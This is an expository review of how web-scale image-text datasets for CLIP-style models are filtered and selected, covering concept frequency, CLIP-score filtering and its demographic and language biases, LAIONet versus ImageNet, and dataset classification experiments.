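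A larger model with 2.3 times as much training scored 81.3% on ImageNet with all languages, against 80.4% with English alone. With the same amount of training, replacing English pairs with pairs from all languages raised accuracy on a landmark test from 52.8% to 65.8%, while accuracy on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, stayed at 37.2%. People probably caption photographs of local landmarks mostly in the local language, so an English-only rule removes many of these examples. English captions already cover household objects such as stoves and toothbrushes, which may explain why accuracy on Dollar Street did not change.

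### Is frequency really the cause?

Frequent concepts also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being more likely to have training images that resemble the test images. Udandarao and colleagues tested whether this similarity explained the log-linear trend by removing the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair part of LAION. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. They also found it in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately designed mix of concepts.

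Wen and colleagues give the main evidence against a tight link. They ranked the ImageNet classes by frequency and by accuracy, and found only a weak correlation between the two for CLIP models trained on 400 million pairs or more. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers depended much more on frequency. Part of the reason is that a classifier compares every image with all the classes, so common classes always compete with rare ones, whereas CLIP compares an image only with the texts in the same batch. When Wen and colleagues trained a classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step, it also became less biased towards common classes.

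They suggest other reasons for the remaining failures, such as ImageNet's separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which a model couldn't learn to tell apart from more photographs.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, which hides the differences within each group. Frequency can therefore predict the average well even if it predicts accuracy on individual classes poorly. Udandarao and colleagues also drew their concepts from many tests besides ImageNet. Outside ImageNet, Wen and colleagues found that frequency still mattered for bird species, flowers and satellite images, so it seems to matter most for specialised subjects that are rare on the web.

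Some mentions are also more useful than others. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions and refers to something directly visible that looks much the same on shoes and on a horse. "Before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually, so a model needs many more examples to learn what "before" means.

### Rare concepts in newer work

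Larger models narrow the gap between scores on Let It Wag! and ImageNet. Among the high-capacity models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, scores on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

Changing the training data can have a large effect without a larger model. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped training images by appearance and sampled each group in proportion to its size raised to a power α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, while α = 0 takes the same number of images from every group. They got the best results with α = 0.2, where a group 200 times larger than another supplies only about 3 times as many images. Completely even sampling scored less than a point lower.

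In a longer run with equal training for both methods, Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy over random sampling from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 46.5% on Let It Wag!. This is better evidence for a causal role than the original correlation, because they changed the sampling while keeping the model and the pool of pairs the same. The simpler capping rule is still used, for example in *MicroCLIP* (2026), which caps microscope images at 5,000 for each combination of cell line and cell structure.

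Models can also combine familiar objects in new ways, but they do this less well when one of the objects is rare. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures of objects that never occurred together in its training data. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations, but its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object appears in 1,000,000 image-text pairs and another in 100, the mean is only 10,000, so the rare object lowers the model's expected accuracy.

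There is less evidence about recent general-purpose models because their developers seldom disclose the training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the historical frequency of emotion words as a substitute for counts from the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, both from 2025, recognised emotions with common names better than ones with rare names, and the pattern held across languages. Emotions with rare names may also be harder to read from a face, so this is weaker evidence than a count of the training pairs would be.

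Balancing how often single concepts appear also leaves their combinations unbalanced. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that pasting an object into an ImageNet photograph lowered CLIP's accuracy if the object had seldom appeared with the photograph's class in training. The measure of co-occurrence adjusts for how common each concept is on its own.

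*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on pictures of cars with misleading surroundings, such as a pickup truck in a city street next to a traffic light. A MetaCLIP 2 model with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet got only 31.2% right in its worst group of pictures, while a SigLIP model with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy got 86.4% right in its worst group. The two models differ in more than their training data, but capping the number of training examples for "pickup" and "street" separately does not make pictures of pickups in streets more common.

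## Filtering web data with a CLIP model: what is kept and what is dropped

MetaCLIP selects image-text pairs by their captions alone. Most other large public datasets use a CLIP model as the filter, usually OpenAI's. OpenAI never published that model's training data, so outsiders cannot check which subjects the model learned well enough to score correctly.

### How LAION was made

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that set out to give researchers a public substitute for CLIP's training data. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe its first large dataset. They extracted images with alt-text from Common Crawl's web pages, then dropped duplicates, texts shorter than 5 characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. OpenAI's CLIP turned each remaining image and text into vectors u and v, which gave the pair a CLIP score:

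CLIP score = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

Its successor, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), has 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The team set the CLIP similarity threshold at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for all other text, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step alone removed about 90% of 50 billion images. The team acknowledges that by curating with CLIP "we also incur its flaws and model biases".

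Whether an image-text pair passes a CLIP filter depends partly on what OpenAI's training data for CLIP covered. If the captions in that data never named a regional dish, a good photo of the dish with a correct caption may score as low as a photo with the wrong caption.

Small changes to the threshold also have large effects. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that raising it by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of LAION-5B.

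### Captions that appear in the image

Buschek and Thorp also looked at the highest-scoring pairs. Most of those above 0.46 were images of text, with alt-text that repeated the same words. The presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer supplies 72 million pairs and seems to fill in the alt-text automatically with the words on each slide.

Images other than slides have this problem too. In *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) inspected examples from LAION and found that up to about 30% of the images displayed part of their own caption. A model can match such an image to its caption by reading the words, without learning what the things they name look like.

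Radenovic and colleagues removed pairs in which at least five characters of visible text matched the caption. They also removed captions that were too simple or described no action. Together, these rules cut almost 80% of the data and improved results by up to 12% in relative terms. The visible-text rule probably accounts for most of the improvement, since *T-MARS* (2023) notes that the caption rules had lowered accuracy in the original tests. *T-MARS* proposes covering the text in an image and scoring what is left. This takes about a tenth as much computation as matching the text to the caption, because the software has to find the text but not read it.

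Whether these pairs are a problem depends on the model's purpose. Radenovic and colleagues wanted a model that recognises objects and scenes, but slides and book covers are useful examples for a model that has to read documents.

### CommonPool and the case for filtering

LAION released only the pairs that passed its filter, so outsiders couldn't compare them with the rest. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) made that comparison possible by releasing CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion pairs that had not been filtered by CLIP score. They found about 88 billion candidates in Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed the 19% that their detectors flagged as explicit or abusive, along with near-copies of test images, and randomly sampled CommonPool from the rest. CLIP still had some influence on CommonPool,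 because the detector for explicit images uses CLIP's features.

In the DataComp benchmark, each team chooses a subset of the pool and trains the same CLIP model on it for the same number of steps. The table gives results in per cent for the largest scale, where every model processes 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats. Retrieval means matching images with captions.

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
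| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| English pairs that pass LAION's threshold | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% that also resemble ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The results in the table are good evidence that filtering works. Filtering by CLIP score alone raised the average by 2.9 points while discarding 70% of the data. Random subsets of the pool gave no better results than the whole pool, and small ones gave much worse results, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter removes. The last set in the table became the DataComp-1B dataset. A model trained on it scored 3.7 points higher on ImageNet than the same model trained on OpenAI's data with the same amount of computation.

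### Filters trained for the job

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a better CLIP model doesn't necessarily make a better filter. One model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP filtered data about as well.

The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Fang, Jose and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M (CC12M), then gradually replaced these with raw pairs from Common Crawl. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell slowly, but even a small share of raw pairs made them much worse at filtering, possibly because a model trained on mismatched captions learns to give mismatches higher scores.

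Their best filter started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP. They trained it further on 357 million unreleased pairs whose captions people had checked, and then on the training sets of ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30k, a set of captioned Flickr photos. The filter kept the top 15% of CommonPool, about 1.9 billion pairs. A model trained on this dataset, DFN-2B, scored 81.4% on ImageNet and an average of 66.9%. The contents of DFN-2B therefore depend on two collections that outsiders can't examine, OpenAI's training data for CLIP and the 357 million checked pairs.

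Fang, Jose and colleagues also trained a filter on CC12M, Conceptual Captions and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock. A model trained on the pairs this filter kept from a pool of 1.28 billion scored 59.1% on ImageNet, against 57.8% when OpenAI's CLIP was the filter. Developers therefore don't need OpenAI's model to filter their data. The new filter still passes on biases from its own training data, since every pair in CC12M had to match a label from Google's image classifier.

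### Whose pictures the filter drops

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) used a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool to audit the filter that keeps the top 30% by CLIP score. The pool doesn't record who appears in a picture or who wrote its caption, so they inferred groups from the text, the image and the website, then compared the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

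For the text, they searched for identity words such as "woman", "Muslim" and "lesbian", but excluded "black" and "white" because these mostly described clothes. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the overall rate. Part of the difference may be that "woman" usually names something a photograph can show, while "bisexual" usually doesn't.

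For the images, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Pictures with a face labelled male passed the filter more often than those with a face labelled female, by 3.8 percentage points. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. These figures imply pass rates of roughly 29% for male faces and 25% for female faces.

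The pattern varied with age. The filter removed younger men at a higher rate than younger women, and older women at a higher rate than older men. In both age groups, the gender with fewer images also lost a larger share of them, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

Hong and colleagues assigned faces to racial groups by comparing CLIP's features for each face with its features for portraits of 597 people who had stated their race. Faces in the Asian group passed the filter least often, followed by the White group, which made up 66.8% of the faces, and then the much smaller Latino and Black groups.

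### Languages, countries and websites

Pass rates differed much more between languages than between men and women. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. Since the filter keeps 30% overall, the average pass rate for other languages must be about 20%, and filtering must raise the share of English to about 57%. After English, Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates.

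Similarly, the country domains with the highest pass rates mostly belonged to Western countries, and those with the lowest mostly belonged to other countries. Server locations showed the same pattern, though a website's server may be far from the people who run it.

Language explains a good part of the gap in pass rates between Western and other countries. When Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with only English captions, the gap shrank, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates.

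Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Agencies sell pictures through search, so they have a reason to describe exactly what each one shows, and these pairs are arguably worth keeping. But the resulting dataset has more posed, professional photographs. The score also doesn't measure whether content is appropriate, and about 25% of pairs from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic, violent or extremist passed, not far below the overall rate.

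### How far to trust the labels

The gender labels are fairly reliable as a record of how software classifies a face. Hong and colleagues compared Rekognition's labels with those from the method based on CLIP's features, and the two agreed on 95.4% of the 5,514 faces for which the CLIP-based method was most confident. The CLIP-based method showed a smaller gap in pass rates, with 27.6% for men and 24.9% for women. Both methods use only two genders, and neither can determine how a person identifies.

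The race labels are less reliable. On 160 portraits held back for testing, the method was right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65.0% for Latina women. Accuracy is probably lower on ordinary web photos, which vary far more in pose and lighting. The labels also come from CLIP features, so they are not independent of the filter under test.

Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's identity causes a pair to fail the filter. Some groups may simply appear more often on sites with poor alt-text. To test for a causal effect, researchers could change one identity word in a caption, keep the image the same and compare the scores.

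### What English-only filtering does to recognition

The audit counts what a filter removes but doesn't show how the loss affects a model. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for the filter that keeps only English captions, which was used for CLIP and many later models. They trained models of the same design on 10 billion examples from WebLI, Google's private web dataset. One version of the data had only English captions, another had captions in all languages, and a third had the same images as the second with every caption translated into English. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

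| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MS-COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The largest gain was on landmarks, as it was for MetaCLIP 2. The English-only model misidentified Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

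The photographs in Dollar Street come with each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated captions from all languages, the gap was 27.4 points. The English filter therefore widened the gap, but most of it must have other causes.

The filter affected image features as well as names. Pouget and colleagues trained linear probes to tell which country a GeoDE picture came from, with up to 25 examples per country. The probes were 23.2% accurate with features from the English-only model and 36.5% accurate with features from the model trained on translated data, so the English-only model had learned less about how places differ.

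They also tried removing about 60% of the pairs with a similarity filter trained on many languages. The model trained on all languages still did better on household objects and landmarks, and its deficit on ImageNet shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6. So using a filter that can score other languages properly doesn't make up for discarding them.

Developers can compromise between the two approaches. Training on the translated data and switching to English for the last sixth of the run matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by 2 points on landmarks, but lost most of the 5.6-point gain. Weighting English and worldwide data equally throughout training did better on landmarks, with 48.3%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points.

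### Do the benchmarks favour the same images as the filters?

A developer who relied on ImageNet and MS-COCO would conclude from Pouget and colleagues' experiments that English-only filtering improves models.

DataComp's best filter is more directly linked to the tests used to evaluate it. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 groups by appearance and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. Adding this step to filtering by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points, but raised the average across all tests by only 1.3.

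Fang, Jose and colleagues ran a sharper test. They built one dataset with a filter whose last stage of training used ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30k, and another with the same filter before that stage. A mid-sized model trained on the first dataset scored higher on ImageNet (76.2% against 72.9%) and on retrieval (61.1% against 59.7%), but its average over all 38 tests was lower (60.9% against 61.2%). That average includes ImageNet, its six variants and the three retrieval tests, so scores on the other 28 tests must have been about 1.2 points lower on average. In a smaller experiment, scores on those other tests rose slightly, so the harm may not be general, but the benefit was clearly concentrated on tests close to the filter's training data.

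This objection weakens the case for filtering but doesn't defeat it. Filtering by the plain CLIP score doesn't use ImageNet's pictures, and it raised the average result on a set of tests that includes satellite images and tissue samples. Gadre and colleagues also found that, across the models they trained, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this average. But its correlation with individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative. A high average is therefore weak evidence about any one use, such as recognising household objects in poor homes.

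### New captions and current practice

Some developers now replace web captions with ones that a model writes from the image. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues saw promise in this in 2022, citing a Google project that had turned 5 billion captions into lists of object names, and Brown and colleagues used model-written captions in 2026. A new caption can make a good picture with useless alt-text usable, but not if a filter has already dropped the picture because of that alt-text. Rewriting captions before filtering could let more images through, but it can't add pictures that never entered the pool because they had no alt-text. The new captions also depend on what the captioning model can name.

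OpenAI's CLIP still shapes public data because it was used to filter datasets such as LAION. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION as the most common substitute for CLIP's unreleased training set. Learned filters have also become established, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) presents the DFN datasets as evidence that such filters work better than hand-written rules.

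Practice on filtering by language is less settled. Pouget and colleagues called for an end to training on English-filtered data, and MetaCLIP 2 was trained on all languages. The 2026 textbook still lists keeping only captions in a target language as a typical cleaning step, along with removing duplicates, very short texts and tiny images.

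## Rebuilding ImageNet from captions: selecting by text or by image

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2025, first posted in 2023), Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing images by their captions alone, as MetaCLIP does, produces a more varied dataset than also using the images themselves. ImageNet's makers found candidate photographs through search engines such as Flickr's, then paid annotators to check whether each one showed the right thing. Shirali and Hardt searched LAION-400M instead and replaced the annotators with rules about captions.

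### From 400 million captions to LAIONet

Each ImageNet class corresponds to a WordNet entry, which gives one or more names for a concept and a short definition. To receive a class label, a LAION caption had to contain one of these names, which 21 million captions did, and be close in meaning to the entry. To test this closeness, Shirali and Hardt joined the entry's name and definition, encoded the combined text and the caption with CLIP's text encoder, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.82.

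Matching names alone would let in many wrong images. "Puma", for example, is one of WordNet's names for the cougar, but on the web it usually means the brand. Shirali and Hardt chose a threshold of 0.82 because it was the highest that still covered most classes.

They then dropped pairs that matched more than one class, images that LAION had tagged as not safe for work, and images that displayed the name of their class as text. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. Its classes vary greatly in size, and about a tenth have fewer than 13 images.

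Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation images when every class counted equally. Weighting the classes by their size in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two sets, which Shirali and Hardt take as a sign that LAIONet's images aren't harder overall.

The drop doesn't depend on using CLIP to compare texts. With MPNet, a text-only encoder, the same procedure gave 831,000 images in 938 classes, and accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points. Keeping only the 50 best-matching captions per class still left a drop of 7 to 10 points for the better models.

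Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that images of the same class vary more in LAIONet. They measured this by comparing CLIP's features for pairs of images within a class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and models tended to do worse where this difference was larger. For example, ImageNet's pillows are mostly rectangular, and the models had trouble with other shapes. They also had trouble with boletes, a kind of mushroom, shown in a frying pan instead of the woods.

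### Why it matters whether selection uses the image

Shirali and Hardt describe LAIONet and ImageNet with causal graphs, in which an arrow means one thing influences another. In both graphs, the class Y influences the image X and the text T, and the image and text may also be linked directly. In LAIONet's graph, the only arrow into the selection decision S comes from the text. ImageNet's graph also has an arrow from the image to S, because annotators looked at the images.

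If selection depends only on the text, then X is independent of S given T:

p(x | t, S = 1) = p(x | t)

So among all the images with a given caption, the selected ones have the same mix as the rest, apart from chance. If selection also depends on the image, the formula for selection bias applies to each caption separately:

p(x | t, S = 1) = p(x | t) p(S = 1 | x, t) / p(S = 1 | t)

Suppose 100 web photos all have the caption "my dog in the garden". In 70 of them the dog stands facing the camera, and in the other 30 it is curled up or half hidden by a bush. A rule that uses only captions can't tell these photos apart, so whether it keeps all of them or a random half, about 30% will show unusual poses. Suppose instead that annotators accept 90% of the typical photos and 40% of the unusual ones. They keep 63 typical and 12 unusual photos, so the unusual share falls from 30% to 16%.

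Selecting by text can still change the mix of images if people caption different kinds of images differently. An owner whose dog is hidden in a bush might write "guess who", and a search for "dog" would miss the photo. Shirali and Hardt expect this effect to be small because they didn't search for visual descriptions. It may be larger than they suggest, because their threshold favours captions that resemble a dictionary entry, and people may write such captions more often for typical pictures.

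### Varying how much the image counts

ImageNetV2 can be used to test this account. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new Flickr images and had annotators select the ones that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who selected it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets with different average selection frequencies. The accuracies in the table come from *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022).

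| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | 63.3 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | 72.7 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | 78.1 |

All three sets have the same source, but Shirali and Hardt found that images within a class became more alike as selection frequency rose. The lowest-frequency set was about as varied as LAIONet, and most models lost about as much accuracy on it as they did on LAIONet. The highest-frequency set was the most like ImageNet.

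That last result is odd, because Recht and colleagues had designed the 0.73 set to match ImageNet, whose average they measured as 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from about ten annotators. Most Flickr candidates were poor, so a candidate that seven out of ten people selected was more likely to owe its score to chance than an ImageNet image with the same score. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, ImageNet averaged 85.2% and the set meant to match it averaged 80.7%. They estimate that correcting for this error reduces an 11.7-point drop in accuracy to 3.6 points. ImageNet's images had therefore passed a stricter selection than the original measurements suggested. Shirali and Hardt reply that their argument depends only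 on how diversity changes from low to high frequency, not on exact values.

A more serious problem is that low selection frequency can also mean the label is wrong. A set with more mislabelled images would look more varied and would lower accuracy, even if annotators had no preference for typical views.

In the published version of their paper, Shirali and Hardt also added a rule to LAIONet that CLIP's image features must match the class name and definition. They relaxed the text threshold to keep the number of images the same. As they gave the image more weight, the datasets became steadily less varied, eventually less so than ImageNet. This is good evidence that selecting by image can reduce diversity, because every version drew on the same pool. But the stricter image rule probably also removed some mislabelled images, and the images CLIP scores highly may differ from those ImageNet's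 annotators would choose.

### Going back to ImageNet's own captions

The two remaining tests use the Flickr texts that Fang and colleagues recovered for ImageNet-Captions. If text alone had determined which images entered ImageNet, these texts should explain the choice. Most were similar to the name and definition of their image's class. For the rest, at least 5% of the other classes were a better match on average. Shirali and Hardt conclude that something besides the text must have influenced selection.

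This is fairly weak evidence, because a keyword search can return a photo whose long description mentions a dog once, even if the description as a whole is closer to "lakeside" or "canoe". Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that low similarity doesn't rule out selection by a search engine, and that the recovered texts may be incomplete.

Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION for the caption most similar to each recovered text and kept its image if the similarity was above 0.7. These images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. If captions determined what images look like, apart from chance, the two sets should have been about equally varied. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when the researchers required closer matches between the texts. LAION-400M contained too few near-identical texts to show whether even closer matches would eliminate it.

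### Differences between Flickr and the wider web

Searching LAION for ImageNet's captions changes both the source of the images and how they are selected. The same caption may accompany different pictures on Flickr, where people mostly share photographs, and on a web page that sells posters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that drawings, paintings and other renditions are far more common in LAION than in ImageNet. Some of the models' failures on LAIONet fit this explanation. Its "Egyptian cat" class includes statues and paintings of cats, which are rare in ImageNet, and the models also had trouble with drawings of hens.

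Annotators may have helped to keep drawings out of ImageNet, in which case part of this difference is due to selection by image. Measuring that part would require the candidates that ImageNet's annotators rejected. The experiments with ImageNetV2 and with the added image rule avoid this problem because each uses a single source. They support the claim that selecting by image reduces variety, but they can't show how much of the gap between ImageNet and LAIONet is due to that selection.

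### Wrong labels on both sides

Some of the accuracy drop may come from labels that mean different things in the two datasets. ImageNet's "brass" class means a memorial plaque, while LAIONet's includes other things made of brass. Shirali and Hardt report that few classes differ this much and that these hardly affect the overall results.

A later dataset, reLAIONet, gives some idea of how much checking the labels need. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes running the LAIONet procedure on a re-release of LAION, used because many of the original links no longer worked. The search found images for up to 997 classes. Twelve reviewers checked up to 70 images per class in two rounds and kept 25,252 images in 757 classes. They started with at most about 70,000 images, and probably fewer, so the share they rejected is uncertain. Testing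 ImageNet classifiers on this cleaner set would help show how much of the drop comes from wrong labels, but the paper uses it to evaluate image generators.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from several classes. The corrected labels raised the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2 points, even though any of an image's valid labels now counted as correct. One possible reason is that models trained on ImageNet learn some of its labelling mistakes, which help them on its validation set but not on LAIONet.

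### CLIP's part in the experiment

LAIONet's selection also depended partly on the images, because LAION's makers had already filtered the pairs by CLIP score. Shirali and Hardt mention this filter but leave it out of their causal graph. They say the filter should have made LAIONet less varied, so it can't easily explain why LAIONet is more varied than ImageNet. However, the filter does weaken their suggestion that LAIONet's images approximate all the images of a class on the web.

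The filter also makes CLIP's zero-shot result less informative. Every LAIONet image has a caption that names its class and whose similarity to the image, as scored by OpenAI's CLIP, was high enough to pass the filter, so CLIP should classify these images relatively easily. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that using CLIP's text encoder to build the dataset may have given CLIP an advantage. Switching to MPNet removes that advantage but not the effect of LAION's filter. The 2-point difference is therefore weak evidence that LAIONet's images are no harder than ImageNet's.

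The measure of diversity also used CLIP, so Shirali and Hardt repeated it with three other image encoders. One gave nearly the same result as CLIP, and the other two showed a larger gap. All three had been trained on the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. Training a classifier tends to make its features for images of the same class more similar. This could make ImageNet's images seem more alike than they are, so CLIP may give a fairer comparison.

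### Training on images found by text

Shirali and Hardt used LAIONet only for testing. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier on an expanded version of LAIONet, whose images were selected by text, and another of the same type on LAION images selected for their similarity to ImageNet's training images. The first scored 55.7% on ImageNet and averaged 26.0% on five tests with shifted data, while the second scored 59.6% and averaged 23.2%. This fits the causal account, since searching with ImageNet's images should return more images like them, which helps on ImageNet but less on other tests.

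Shirali and Hardt advise dataset builders who want diversity to select images by something brief, such as a caption, rather than by the full image. But training on ImageNet itself gave 77.9% and 33.4%, much better than either alternative, even on the shifted tests. Feuer and colleagues think cheaper methods do worse largely because of wrong labels and uneven class sizes. In the set selected by text, 59% of the classes had 500 images or fewer. Greater variety within each class didn't make up for these problems.

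### What the account predicts for CC3M and RedCaps

The same reasoning suggests that dogs in CC3M look more alike than dogs in all web images with similar captions. CC3M's captions had to match labels from Google's image classifier, so selection depended on the image as well as the text. If two photos have the caption "a dog on a sofa", the one showing only a tail is less likely to be labelled "dog", though it could still pass if the classifier recognises the sofa. Conceptual 12M kept this rule, so it should show the same effect.

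For RedCaps, Desai and colleagues chose whole Reddit communities and took nearly every eligible image post. Apart from filtering with face and nudity detectors, their selection depended little on what each image looked like, which should have preserved odd angles and cluttered backgrounds. But Reddit's users had already selected the images by choosing which photos to post and upvote. They may prefer a cat in a strange position to one sitting still, whereas ImageNet's annotators had to confirm that a picture showed a given class. Selection by people who see the images could therefore increase variety instead of reducing it.

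Researchers could test the CC3M hypothesis without Google's rejected pairs. They could take web images with nearly identical captions, filter them with a public image tagger and the same matching rule, and compare how varied the images are before and after.

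## Can a network tell which dataset an image came from?

In dataset classification, researchers train a network on images labelled only with the name of their dataset, then measure how often it classifies new images correctly. If the datasets were random samples from the same pool of pictures, accuracy would be no better than chance. Accuracy above chance means that the datasets differ in some way that can be detected from a single image.

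### The 2011 game

Torralba and Efros introduced the test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets and trained a simple linear classifier on hand-designed features. It identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

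Some of these datasets were built for different purposes, such as collecting street scenes or single objects, so their images were bound to look different. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped out of five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, while ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

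Torralba and Efros also measured how well a model trained on one dataset performs on another. For finding images that contain cars, the average score across six datasets was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. They suggest several causes, including selection bias, photographers' habits and different definitions of "car". Dataset classification uses only the images, so it can't detect differences in definition.

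### The same game with web data

The datasets of 2011 were small, but networks can also tell huge web collections apart. Liu and He trained a modern network on a million images each from YFCC, Conceptual 12M (CC12M) and DataComp. It identified the correct dataset for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse as many labelled training images as they liked while answering.

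To check that the network wasn't just memorising images, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as three datasets. With small samples, the network learned its training images perfectly but scored about 33% on new ones, no better than guessing. With large samples, it couldn't learn even the training images. So the method doesn't find differences between datasets drawn at random from the same source.

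However, it is very sensitive to real differences. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by trying to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure, yet a network could tell its images from ImageNet's validation images 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu and He also tried every combination of three datasets out of six, adding WIT, LAION and ImageNet to the original three. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four, with accuracies from 62.8% to 72.1%, are the four that contain both DataComp and LAION. A network that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between those two would score 67%. Both were filtered from Common Crawl using CLIP, so it makes sense that their images look alike.

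### Removing information from the images

Liu and He left open what the network was detecting. To find out, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what remained. Their accuracy on the original images was slightly lower than Liu and He's because they trained for about a quarter as long.

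| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| Outlines from an edge detector | 71.0 |
| Maps of object categories | 69.8 |
| Paragraph-long machine-written captions | 66.1 |
| One-sentence machine-written captions | 63.8 |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 61.9 |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| The image's mean colour | 48.5 |

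For the maps, software assigned each pixel to one of 150 categories, such as wall or sky, and gave each category its own colour. LLaVA, a vision-language model, generated the captions, and a text model then classified them without access to the images. Mean colour helps identify the dataset mainly because YFCC's photos are darker than the others.

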